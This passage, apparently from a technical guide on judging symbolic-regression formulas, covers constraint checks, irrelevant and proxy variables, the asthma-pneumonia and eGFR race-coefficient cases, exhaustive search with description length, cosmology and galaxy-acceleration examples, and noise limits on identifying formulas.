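Software can also check a verbal description of a formula. Mayrhuber and colleagues had one language model explain each formula and another reconstruct the formula from the explanation, then compared the original and the reconstruction on 200 inputs. All 50 explanations of ωL passed, as did 90% of those for a set of trigonometric data, even though the formulas fit that data poorly (R² of 0.12 to 0.30). An expert who reads a passing explanation knows what the formula computes but not whether the formula is right, as Mayrhuber and colleagues point out.

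### Properties imposed during the search

Many programs now apply these checks while they search. For example, *DISCOVER* (2026) tracks units and discards formulas that combine them wrongly. This saves time and can lead to better formulas, but an expert who then finds the units consistent has learned nothing new about the formula.

Suppose 90% of correct formulas and 30% of incorrect ones would pass a certain check. A pass then triples the odds that a formula is correct. But if the program has already discarded every formula that fails, all the remaining formulas pass, whether they are correct or not, so a pass doesn't change the odds.

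Xiao and colleagues designed their method to avoid what they call pseudo-equations, which fit the data closely but break scientific principles. A language model suggests principles, human experts compare them with patterns in the training data, and the language model turns the approved ones into a program that checks each candidate equation. The search allows violations at first and penalises them more heavily as it goes on. Adding the same constraints to PySR improved its predictions outside the training range.

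One of their problems concerns the growth of *E. coli*. The experts noted that growth in the data peaked at 37 °C and pH 7, and the resulting formula contains the terms (37 − T)² and |pH − 7|. These values were already part of the process, so their appearance in the formula doesn't independently confirm it, though a biologist might find them familiar and reassuring.

Checking an imposed property can still reveal a fault in the software. The constraints for *E. coli* also required growth to have a single peak as temperature changes. The temperature part of the published formula is

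e^(−(37 − T)²/(2 × 2.69²)) × e^(−(T − 37)/2.72) × (1 + max(T − 35, 0)/4.06)

It is 1.63 at 34.3 °C, 1.58 at 35 °C and 1.68 at 35.8 °C, so it has two peaks with a small dip between them. A program that tests only some temperatures, or tolerates small dips, could miss this.

A formula can also satisfy every constraint and still be wrong. In another problem, the concentration A of a chemical changes at the rate

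−0.1899A² + 0.4598A² / (0.7498A⁴ + 1)

The constraints required the concentration to settle at its equilibrium value, which Xiao and colleagues identified from the training data, and never to become negative. The search returned a tower of nested powers that meets these requirements. These are the rates at four concentrations:

| Concentration A | True rate | Rate from the formula found |
|---|---|---|
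| 1.17 (near equilibrium) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.077 |
| 0.1 | 0.0027 | 0.0209 |

The formula is accurate near equilibrium but almost eight times too high at a concentration of 0.1. Near zero concentration, the true rate is proportional to A², so halving the concentration should cut the rate to about a quarter. This relationship wasn't one of the constraints, so a chemist who knew it could have caught the error.

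Xiao and colleagues also prove that suitable constraints tighten a bound on prediction error, provided the true formula satisfies them. But the proof assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so the bound doesn't apply at concentrations the data didn't cover.

Constraints can also be wrong, and an expert might not notice the mistake from a formula's accuracy alone. When Xiao and colleagues deliberately set the best conditions for *E. coli* to incorrect values, 15 °C and pH 4, the resulting formulas predicted about as well as those from a search without constraints.

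Taskin and colleagues use a language model to score formulas for units, simplicity and realism. Their program minimises a weighted sum of prediction error, formula size and a penalty based on those scores. Their prompt includes the example x = v₀t + 0.5gt², with a units score of 0.95 out of 1, although its units are consistent. The scores are therefore closer to an opinion than to a strict unit check. If the program has already selected a formula for looking realistic, an expert's impression that it looks realistic adds less evidence than it seems to.

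When the instructions included both the true formula and other information about the experiment, the search recovered the correct structure every time. This shows that the search can find an answer it has been given. It did equally well when the instructions described the variables and the experiment but left out the formula. That is better evidence, though the language models had probably seen all three test formulas in training, since they are standard physics.

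To keep some checks informative, an expert can withhold a few known properties from the search. For the circuit, they could require correct units and an impedance of at least R, but not mention that the impedance must become infinite as the frequency falls to zero. If the search finds a formula with that limit, the limit is evidence for the formula. The expert must also not use that property to choose among the candidates, because that would impose it after the search instead of during it.

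## Asking what the variables and coefficients stand for

A formula can have consistent units, the right signs and sensible limits, and still contain variables that have nothing to do with the outcome. It can also contain useful variables but mislead a reader about what would happen if someone changed one of them. Algebra alone can't reveal either problem, so an expert also has to ask where each variable came from and what each coefficient measures.

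### Irrelevant variables

In one task of the 2022 competition, de Franca and colleagues gave the programs 20 variables but used only the ten odd-numbered ones to generate the target:

y = 0.11x₁³ + 0.91x₃x₅ + 0.68x₇x₉ + 0.26x₁₁²x₁₃ + 0.16x₁₅x₁₇x₁₉

The even-numbered variables were random. The formula with the best combined score for accuracy, simplicity and leaving out irrelevant variables came from PySR:

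7.1x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.27x₆²x₇

De Franca and colleagues point out that the formula uses two irrelevant variables, x₂ and x₆, and misses some of the true ones. Accuracy was a poor guide to whether a program had chosen the right variables. The most accurate program, PS-Tree, was also the worst at leaving out irrelevant variables.

The PySR formula may be better than it looks, however. Suppose its subscripts count only the relevant variables, so that x₂ means the second of them (x₃) and x₆ means the sixth (x₁₁). The formula then becomes

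7.1x₁ + x₃x₅ + 0.27x₁₁²x₁₃

The last two terms nearly match terms in the generating formula. The first term could be a straight-line approximation to 0.11x₁³, since the best line for inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10 has a slope of 6.6. A search would be unlikely to get this close by combining random numbers, so the published formula may have the wrong subscripts. Even with those corrected, it would lack two of the generating formula's five terms. Before judging any variable, an expert should check that each symbol refers to the column of data they think it does.

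*Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues, 2022) studied irrelevant variables on a larger scale, testing eight programs on 120 physics equations with and without one to three "dummy" variables, which were columns of random numbers. Real experiments can produce irrelevant columns too. Someone studying friction might record contact area and speed, although the textbook law, F = μN, needs only the coefficient of friction and the force pressing the surfaces together.

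With dummy variables in the data, about 65% of PySR's formulas contained at least one, as did 56% of those from a program called DSR and all of those from one called E2E. Many of these formulas were still very accurate. The percentages that Matsubara and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

| Program | Formulas with R² above 0.999 | Of these, formulas with a dummy variable |
|---|---|---|
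| DSR | 52 | 23 |
| uDSR | 37 | 25 |
| E2E | 15 | 15 |
| PySR | 11 | 0 |
| AFP | 10 | 3 |
| AFP-FE | 7 | 0 |
| AI Feynman | 2 | 1 |
| gplearn | 0 | – |

Half of the formulas with an R² above 0.999 (67 out of 134) contained a dummy variable, meaning one with no connection to the outcome. For PySR, passing this threshold was a good sign that the formula had no dummy variables, but PySR passed it much less often when the data contained them (11 times, compared with 57 without). DSR passed it 52 times with dummy variables in the data and 51 times without, so its accuracy seemed unaffected. But the number of equations DSR recovered, allowing for a constant offset or factor, fell from 19 to 4 when the data contained dummy variables.

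A random dummy variable can remain in an accurate formula if its contribution is tiny. The dummy variables ranged in size from about 10⁻³³ to 10³³. If a dummy variable d is about 10⁻²⁰, μN + d predicts friction just as well as μN. An expert can catch this by putting realistic numbers into each term, or by replacing the suspect variable with its average and recalculating R² on data not used for fitting. If R² hardly changes, the formula probably doesn't need the variable for prediction.

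A checker can also add columns of random numbers to their own data before running a search. If the resulting formula uses them, the presence of any other variable in it is weak evidence that the variable matters.

### Proxies for the real inputs

Removing a variable and recalculating R² is less informative when the variable is a proxy, meaning that it helps predict the outcome only because it is related to the real inputs. De Franca and colleagues tested this with another generating formula:

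y = 0.77x₁x₂ + 1.52x₂x₃ + 1.2x₄² + 0.31x₁x₄x₅ + 0.23x₃x₄x₅

In the hardest version of the task, the data also included a noisy copy of each of the five terms, numbered x₆ to x₁₀. Noise made up about a tenth of the variance in each copy. A program could recover the exact formula only by ignoring the copies, but the best-scoring one, again from PySR, used three of them:

x₁₀ + 1.53x₂x₃ + 1.23x₄² + x₆ + x₉

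De Franca and colleagues attribute this result to the programs' bias toward simple formulas. The three copies have one node each, while the products they replace have 19 nodes in total.

The formula predicts well but omits x₁ and x₅. Its derivative with respect to x₁ is zero, although the true rate of change is 0.77x₂ + 0.31x₄x₅. A reader could wrongly conclude that x₁ doesn't matter unless they know that x₆ and x₉ are noisy measurements of quantities that depend on x₁.

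A proxy may be enough for prediction. Schnur and Chawla's body-fat formula uses waist size as a proxy, and nobody should conclude from it that narrowing the waist with a tighter belt removes fat. The danger is greater when the action someone might infer from a formula is less obviously absurd.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which said that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what the researchers learned from this model.

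The pattern was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8% of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care and 25% would die without it, while 11% of other patients die under ordinary care. A model trained on hospital records would correctly predict a lower risk for the patients with asthma. But if a hospital sent them home because of that prediction, their risk would rise to 25%.

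The rule was easy to catch because it was written out separately and contradicted what doctors believed about asthma. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question it. The project's doctors provided the explanation. They said the rule was probably a true pattern and suggested that people with asthma notice breathing problems earlier and seek help sooner.

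Sending patients with asthma home may be less dangerous if they survive because they arrive while their pneumonia is still mild than if they survive because of intensive care. Both of the doctors' explanations are plausible, and a formula that contains only asthma and the risk of death can't distinguish them.

The project's neural network was more accurate than its simpler models. On one dataset, it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen patient who survived. The researchers still decided not to use the network on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns it had learned.

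Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σfᵢ(xᵢ) + Σfᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve, or a heat map for a pair of variables. The model has 56 of these terms, built from many small decision trees, so it is not a short formula. It resembles Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's models, in which the reader looks at learned curves as graphs. The case is therefore evidence for readable models in general and only indirectly for short formulas. But the project's logistic regression, which is a formula, also had a negative weight on asthma.

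The additive model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data. It again associated asthma with lower risk. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which the researchers on the 1990s project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommend investigating before changing the model.

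An expert can edit the asthma term by setting it to zero or making it positive. The data contain few patients with asthma who went without aggressive treatment, so they are a poor basis for choosing the size of a positive value. Caruana warns that removing the asthma column before training doesn't solve the problem, because other variables related to asthma, such as wheezing, could reproduce part of the same pattern.

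Whether the model needs editing depends on its use. An insurer that wants to predict deaths under existing care should keep the asthma term, because it makes the predictions more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to admit should not rely on the term. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

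### Familiar names and expected signs

The pneumonia model also shows how a variable's name can mislead. "Heart rate" was zero for 91% of patients, because the records used zero when nobody had measured the heart rate or when staff assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, which includes the normal range. The variable therefore meant something like "heart rate, if abnormal". Someone who entered a normal rate of 70 would be using a part of the curve where the model had no data.

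Similarly, the model predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, was recorded as zero. For most of them, zero meant the test hadn't been done or staff assumed a normal result. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. Part of the coefficient or curve for a laboratory test can therefore reflect a doctor's decision to order it.

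Experts are less likely to question a term that agrees with their expectations. In the model, patients with cancer have a higher risk, and Caruana and colleagues offer sensible reasons for this, such as drugs that suppress the immune system. But the cancer term, like the asthma term, describes an association in records of treated patients. If differences in treatment had exaggerated the effect of cancer, the term would still have the expected sign, so a reader would have little reason to investigate.

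An expert can also easily invent an explanation for a detail that may not be real, and having an explanation does not show that it is right. The model's risk score jumps slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed patients' activity, health insurance or willingness to seek care. They also acknowledge that such details could come from overfitting, from correlations or interactions with other variables, or from something nobody measured.

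### Race in a kidney formula

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is impractical in routine care, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle and that the kidneys remove. NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, a page from the US government's kidney research institute, records the 2009 CKD-EPI equation. With creatinine, C, in milligrams per decilitre, it is

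GFR = 141 × min(C/κ, 1)^α × max(C/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.411 for men and −0.329 for women. The result is in millilitres per minute for a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. The equation came from ordinary rather than symbolic regression, but an expert can check it in the same way.

Take a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4. This is above 0.9, so the "min" part equals 1 and the estimate without the race coefficient is

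141 × (1.4/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993⁶⁰ = 141 × 0.586 × 0.656 = 54

A formula might estimate a man's kidney filtration rate at about 54. If the laboratory records him as Black, it multiplies this estimate by 1.159 and reports 63. Doctors use a rate below 60 as a threshold for chronic kidney disease, so the coefficient can determine whether the result suggests he has it.

The coefficient means that the equation's GFR estimate is 15.9% higher for a Black patient than for a non-Black patient with the same creatinine level, age and sex. Equivalently, at the same GFR, age and sex, the equation implies that a Black patient's creatinine is about 13% higher, provided it is above κ. The coefficient does not mean that Black people's kidneys filter 15.9% more blood. In the data behind the equation, Black participants had a lower measured GFR on average than others (56 compared with 73), but a higher one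 on average for a given creatinine level.

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, a review of the equation's history, traces the coefficient to this kind of observed difference in measured GFR. The developers treated age, sex and race as stand-ins for influences on creatinine other than kidney function, particularly muscle mass. Muscle mass is a plausible explanation because more muscle produces more creatinine. But the developers' data on muscle mass were incomplete, so the fitted coefficient couldn't show whether muscle explained the difference.

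Critics objected that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that a single coefficient does not account for the variety among people whom a clinic records as Black. They were also concerned because a higher estimate can delay diagnosis or treatment for Black Americans, who already have a disproportionate share of kidney failure. Some hospitals stopped using the coefficient but left the rest of the equation unchanged.

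In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology formed a task force to reconsider the use of race. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, the task force worked for ten months and compared alternatives on criteria including accuracy, the availability of tests and consequences for care. The task force recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new creatinine equation, which researchers had fitted to the same data as before but without race. For the man in the example, the 2021 equation gives 58 whatever his race.

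Removing race didn't remove the errors. These are the median differences between estimated and measured GFR in a separate group of 4,050 people:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine equation, with the race coefficient | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 creatinine equation, leaving out the coefficient | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 creatinine equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
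| 2012 equation using cystatin C, without race | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low |

Cystatin C is another substance in the blood that the kidneys filter. The equation based on it doesn't use race, yet it has little average error in either group. This suggests that the 1.159 mostly reflected something about creatinine rather than about kidneys.

The muscle explanation may not be enough either. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, describes a study by Hsu's research group in which leaving race out of creatinine equations made them less accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for various other influences on creatinine. If the measured influences fully explained the difference, adjusting for them should have removed most of the added error.

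Someone who cares only about average accuracy could therefore defend the 2009 coefficient, while someone concerned about how medicine uses race could reject it without disputing the data. Laboratories have also made different choices. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black patients, and recommends using cystatin C more often.

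People could challenge the coefficient because they could see it and calculate what it did to a patient's result. That would have been much harder if race had affected the estimate through thousands of weights. Even so, the coefficient wasn't removed immediately. An earlier, widely used equation had a similar coefficient of 1.212, and the muscle explanation made such numbers seem reasonable. The asthma rule, by contrast, looked wrong at once, so doctors looked for a reason.

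### What a causal reading would require

To read a coefficient causally, an expert first has to say what someone would change and what would stay the same. In the pneumonia case, a useful question is what would happen to a particular patient with asthma if the hospital sent them home instead of to intensive care. We can't answer this from the asthma term, because it is estimated by comparing different patients who received different treatment. The change is hard to define for race, so a study of a specific influence on creatinine, such as muscle mass or diet, would be easier to interpret.

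The expert also has to check the direction of cause and effect. In the kidney equation, a lower creatinine level gives a higher GFR estimate, but poor filtration raises creatinine, not the other way round. If the man in the example lost muscle and his creatinine fell from 1.4 to 1.2, his estimate without the race coefficient would rise from 54 to 65, even if his kidneys hadn't changed. The COVID-19 formulas in the 2022 competition could use mask mandates as an input, and a positive coefficient on mandates might mean only that governments introduce them when cases are rising.

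The strongest evidence would come from an experiment that changes the variable at random and compares the outcomes with the formula's predictions. Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising patients' care is usually unethical. Without an experiment, researchers would need records of the factors that influenced both treatment and survival, such as how ill each patient was on arrival. They would also need similar patients who received different care. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, researchers could estimate what would have happened to them at home only by making assumptions that the data couldn't test.

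Refitting the formula with different variables also helps, because it shows whether a coefficient changes, as the vaccination weight does in Lipton's flu example. Ten more years of age lower the kidney equation's estimate by about 7% in the 2009 version and by about 6% in the 2021 version, which researchers fitted to the same people without race as a variable. The effect of ageing on those people's kidneys can't have depended on which variables the researchers included, so at least one of these figures is not that effect.

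A coefficient that stays the same after refitting may still not be causal. If most hospitals send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, researchers could find the same negative asthma coefficient in data from one hospital after another.

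## Comparing the formula with others that fit as well

An expert can check a formula's algebra, units, signs and coefficients without learning how many other formulas would have passed the same checks. If 39 wrong formulas fit the data as well as the one being checked, and each has a 30% chance of passing, about 12 of them would pass on average. The expert usually can't see these other formulas, because most programs return a single formula or a short Pareto front.

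### Searching every short formula

An ordinary search tries only some of the possible formulas, so it can't show how many good ones exist and may miss the best one. Desmond compared five programs with an exhaustive search, and four of them never found the formula that generated the normal-density data.

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, avoid this problem by trying every formula up to a chosen size. In their main example, a formula can contain eight symbols: the variable x, an adjustable constant, the reciprocal, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. The program works in four steps:

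1. It generates every possible shape of expression tree. Each node takes zero, one or two inputs, so there are 3⁴ = 81 ways to list four nodes, but only four of these lists make a complete tree.
2. It fills each shape with every suitable combination of symbols. Up to size 10, this produces 5.2 million formulas.
3. It removes duplicates. For example, θ + x is the same as x + θ, and θ₀ + θ₁ + x needs only one constant. About 134,000 distinct formulas remain.
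4. It fits the constants in each formula, starting from up to 30 random sets of values, and ranks the results.

The search is exhaustive only for the chosen symbols and sizes. It couldn't return a formula containing a sine, for instance, and it handled only one input variable. The computation also grows exponentially with formula size, so Desmond expects that even much faster computers would raise the size limit by only about one node.

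### Description length

To rank formulas of different sizes, Bartlett and colleagues use description length. Imagine sending a dataset to someone by first sending a formula, then the errors it leaves. The total amount of information is

L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H)

where D is the data and H is the formula. The best formula has the smallest total. All logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

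The penalty for errors is −log ℒ, where ℒ is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the formula when its constants have their best values. Larger errors make the data less probable and so increase the penalty.

If a formula's tree has k nodes, each containing one of n different symbols, there are nᵏ possible lists of symbols, so specifying the formula's structure takes log(nᵏ) = k log n nats. Any whole number c that appears when the program simplifies the formula, such as the 2 in 2x, adds log c nats.

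The cost of a constant θ depends on how precisely the sender states it. Rounding to the nearest Δ leaves about |θ|/Δ possible values, which cost log(|θ|/Δ) nats, plus log 2 for the sign. A larger Δ saves information but makes the fit worse. If I is the curvature of −log ℒ at the best value, an error of d in the constant adds about ½Id² to the cost of the errors. Rounding spreads d evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, so d² averages Δ²/12 and the added cost averages IΔ²/24. The sum IΔ²/24 − log Δ is smallest when Δ = √(12/I). With this choice, stating the constant costs

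log(|θ|/Δ) + log 2 = log|θ| + ½ log I − ½ log 3

The full description length is therefore

L(D) = −log ℒ + k log n + Σ log cⱼ + Σ(log|θᵢ| + ½ log Iᵢ − ½ log 3)

Bartlett and colleagues leave out the average loss of fit from rounding, which is half a nat per constant. Including it would slightly favour formulas with fewer constants.

### From description length to probability

Description length also has a Bayesian interpretation. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of a formula (its probability given the data) is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives the data. Desmond shows that L(D) is approximately the negative logarithm of this posterior, apart from a constant shared by all formulas. The k log n and log c terms act as the prior, which makes longer formulas less probable before anyone looks at the data. A formula whose description length is 7 nats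 shorter than another's is e⁷, or about 1,100, times as probable.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, derive the same connection from Bayes' theorem. Their prior is based on how often each operation appears in a collection of published formulas. They also show how the common rule of choosing the formula at the "knee" of the Pareto front can fail. They generated data from a constant, 31, plus noise, at three sample sizes and four noise levels. PySR's default settings returned a more complicated formula every time, because the simplest formula is at the end of the front and can't be its knee. The Bayesian program always returned a constant. An expert interpreting PySR's formulas would have been explaining a relationship that didn't exist.

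The Bayesian approach still requires someone to choose a prior, and k log n does not reflect any knowledge of the subject. Desmond points out that sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) have the same structural cost, although physicists often add sines and very rarely nest them.

The choice matters most when data are scarce. Desmond ranked formulas for the energy that may have driven cosmic inflation, a brief period of very rapid expansion in the early universe. Only three measured numbers were available to test them. With the k log n prior, the winner was

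exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ))))

where φ is the strength of the field behind inflation. Desmond doubts that any sensible physical theory would produce this formula. With a prior based on formulas that theorists had already proposed, one of the winners was θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²), which looks more reasonable. But an expert who finds it plausible adds little independent evidence, because resemblance to existing theories helped it win.

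### The expansion of the universe

Bartlett and colleagues tested whether exhaustive search would recover the Friedmann equation, which gives the universe's expansion rate H in standard cosmology:

H² = θ₀ + θ₁(1 + z)³

The redshift z measures how much the expansion has stretched light on its way to us, so a higher redshift means an earlier time. The first term represents dark energy and the second represents matter.

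The Friedmann equation ranked 39th on a dataset of 32 estimates of the expansion rate from ageing galaxies, and 37th on a dataset of 1,590 supernovae (exploding stars). The top-ranked formula for the galaxies was θ₀(1 + z)², which was about 1,240 times as probable as the Friedmann equation under the k log n prior. For the supernovae it was θ₀(1 + z)^(1+z), which was about 136 times as probable under the same prior.

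These are the description lengths in nats for the galaxy data, with slight differences in the totals due to rounding:

| Part | θ₀(1 + z)² | Friedmann equation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 8.36 | 7.28 |
| Structure | 5.49 | 12.48 |
| Constants | 2.53 | 3.76 |
| Total | 16.39 | 23.51 |

The Friedmann equation fits better than the top-ranked formula by about 1 nat, but the penalty for its structure is 7 nats larger. The program treats 1 + z as a single variable x and builds powers by multiplication. The top-ranked formula, θ₀ × x × x, has five nodes and three different symbols, which gives a penalty of 5 log 3 = 5.49 nats. The Friedmann equation has nine nodes and four different symbols, which gives 9 log 4 = 12.48 nats.

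Ranking by accuracy would have placed the equation much lower. Even a more flexible version, in which the exponent 3 could vary, was only the 829th most accurate formula on the galaxy data and the 202nd on the supernova data. A program that kept only the Pareto front would have discarded it.

None of this refutes the Friedmann equation, because it can barely be distinguished from the competing formulas with these data. With the constants fitted to the galaxy data, the winning formula gives an expansion rate 9% lower than the Friedmann equation's at redshift 0, 2% higher at redshift 1 and 10% lower at redshift 2. The measurements are typically uncertain by about 20%.

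The supernova winner resembles the Friedmann equation for a different reason. At small z, (1 + z)^(1+z) is approximately 1 + z + z². If matter makes up 31.5% of the universe's energy, the Friedmann equation is proportional to about 1 + 0.945z + 0.945z². Bartlett and colleagues suggest that this match may be a coincidence that arises because matter's share is close to a third. Desmond gives the same explanation for both datasets, but it doesn't work for the galaxy winner, since (1 + z)² expands to 1 + 2z + z².

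Bartlett and colleagues then generated data from the Friedmann equation to see how many measurements they would need to recover it. For the equation to rank first, they needed about 1,000 measurements with 20% uncertainties, a few hundred with 10%, and ten with 5%. An expert who wants to narrow the list of rivals may therefore gain more from making measurements more precise than from collecting more of them.

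### Accelerations in galaxies

Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the gravity of visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute this to dark matter. Under a rival theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), gravity or inertia behaves differently at very low accelerations. In *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023) looked for the formula that best relates the observed acceleration to x, the acceleration that visible matter alone should cause. Both accelerations are in units of 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared.

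MOND requires the observed acceleration to equal x when x is large and to be proportional to √x when x is small. It doesn't fix the formula in between, so astronomers have proposed several. One, called the RAR formula after the radial acceleration relation, is

x / (1 − e^(−√(x/g₀)))

where g₀ is a fitted constant. Desmond and colleagues compared such formulas with every formula up to size 9 that they could build from 11 symbols. They used 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies, then repeated the search on simulated data that they had generated from the RAR formula. The simulations had the same number of points and the same uncertainties as the real data. The table shows how many nats each standard formula was behind the winner:

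| Formula | Real galaxies | Data simulated from the RAR formula |
|---|---|---|
| RAR | 57.9 | 6.3 |
| "Simple" MOND formula | 55.8 | 23.7 |
| "Standard" MOND formula | 343.1 | 125.0 |
| Double power law, with four constants | 34.5 | 16.6 |

The standard formulas did badly on the real galaxies, but the winner has an obvious fault. It is

0.84 × (|x − 0.02|^0.38 + x)

This formula gives about 0.15 at x = 0.01 and 0.17 at x = 0.03, but only 0.017 at x = 0.02. Desmond and colleagues found nothing in the data to explain the sharp dip. They attribute it to the limit on the formula's size, since a kink is the simplest way for a short formula to change slope abruptly.

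The winner had a posterior probability of 93%, but only relative to the other formulas in the search. The scores were still improving between sizes 8 and 9, so a longer formula might have beaten it. An astronomer who excluded formulas with kinks would move down to the seventh:

x + x^0.52 × 1.87^(−0.52x)

It is smooth, close to what MOND requires at both extremes, and still about 34 nats ahead of the "Simple" formula.

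The simulated data are a more worrying test, because the correct answer is known. Fifteen formulas scored better than the RAR formula that had generated the data. The winner was 0.0091 + 0.63x + √x, which compares with the true formula as follows:

| x | True formula | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 65.4 (the highest in the data) | 65.4 | 49.3 |

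The two formulas are almost identical in the middle of the range but disagree at high accelerations. There, the winning formula approaches 63% of the Newtonian value, so an astronomer who trusted it would conclude that Newton's laws fail where the true formula agrees with them. At low accelerations, only two of the top ten formulas were proportional to √x.

A longer law is even harder to recover. Desmond and colleagues also simulated data from a version of MOND in which the gravity of surrounding galaxies matters. Its formula has size 59, and describing its structure alone takes 140 nats. Even on the data simulated from it, this formula scored 130 nats worse than the best one.

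They conclude that the real measurements can neither demonstrate MOND nor rule it out. The most useful new data would cover a wider range of accelerations.

### Too much noise to identify the formula

A better search won't help if the data are so noisy that a constant becomes more probable than the true formula. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, estimate the noise level at which this happens.

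Suppose the true formula's values have variance δ² and the noise has variance s². With N data points, the constant's larger errors cost it (N/2) log(1 + δ²/s²) nats. But the true formula costs Δ nats more for its structure, and if it has k constants, they cost about ((k − 1)/2) log N more than a single constant. The two formulas are equally probable when

(N/2) log(1 + δ²/s²) = Δ + ((k − 1)/2) log N

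We can restate this in terms of R². The true formula has an R² of about δ²/(δ² + s²), so the constant wins when this is below

1 − e^(−c/N), where c = 2Δ + (k − 1) log N

Suppose a hypothetical formula has two constants, and its structure takes 15 more nats to describe than that of a constant model. With 25 data points, nobody could identify the formula from the data alone if its R² were below 0.74. That threshold falls to 0.29 with 100 points and 0.09 with 400.

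Identification can also fail at lower noise levels, because another formula may score better than the true one before the constant does. In one experiment, Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues generated 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. Other formulas began to score better than the true one on some datasets when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6, and on nearly all of them when it was above 2.

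In theory, enough data can overcome any amount of noise, provided the analyst has described the noise correctly. In the simulated galaxies, the top-ranked formula had a higher likelihood than the true one, and Desmond and colleagues warn that more data of the same kind wouldn't have brought the true formula to the top. Their calculation treated errors in the accelerations approximately, and they found that this approximation slightly biased the fitted constants.

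The threshold applies to what anyone can learn from the data alone. An expert who knows from theory that a constant can't be right has more information and may still identify the formula, but the evidence for it then comes mainly from the theory.

Even if the formula is not the correct one, it may predict new cases in the same range nearly as well. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that when the noise was far below or far above the threshold, the most probable formula predicted about as well as the noise allowed. Predictions were worse near the threshold, where many different formulas had similar description lengths.

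Researchers call such a collection of nearly equal models a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of a crime. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo report that when noise is low enough for the true formula to be identified, the formulas with similar description lengths also resemble it, so choosing the wrong one matters less. Near the noise level where the true formula can no longer be identified, however, the set contains formulas that describe the same data in conflicting ways. The two researchers add that this seems to be normal for real datasets.

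An expert can compare the leading formulas for a clue about how far to trust their structure. If they differ only in small terms, the structure they share is probably sound, at least within the range of the data. If they score about the same but one contains a logarithm, another a power and a third a sine, the expert shouldn't read much into any of them.

### Many good models can include a simple one

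Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that having many good models is an advantage for anyone who wants a readable one. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001 and used it to argue that statisticians couldn't tell which model had generated their data. He also believed that accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin replies that when there are many good models, an accurate one doesn't usually have to be complex.

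The argument depends on simple models being able to approximate complex ones. For example, x + 0.01x² never differs from 1.01x by more than 0.0025 when x is between 0 and 1. If the noise is much larger than that, both formulas will predict about equally well, and an analyst can use the straight line. The larger the set of good models, the more likely it is to include a simple one.

Noise strengthens the effect because it makes complex models perform worse on new data. Analysts then restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of these perform about equally well. Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems, such as predicting a medical outcome, and to simple models that can approximate the complex ones well enough. The argument doesn't show that a smooth, precisely measured curve like the one for aluminium has a short formula.

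Rudin's argument supports using a short formula for prediction, but it doesn't show that the formula generated the data. If noise makes a simple formula easy to find, it probably makes several easy to find, and they may contain different variables. Rudin accepts Breiman's point about this and recommends studying causes with methods that don't depend on choosing a single model.

### Asking for the rivals and comparing them

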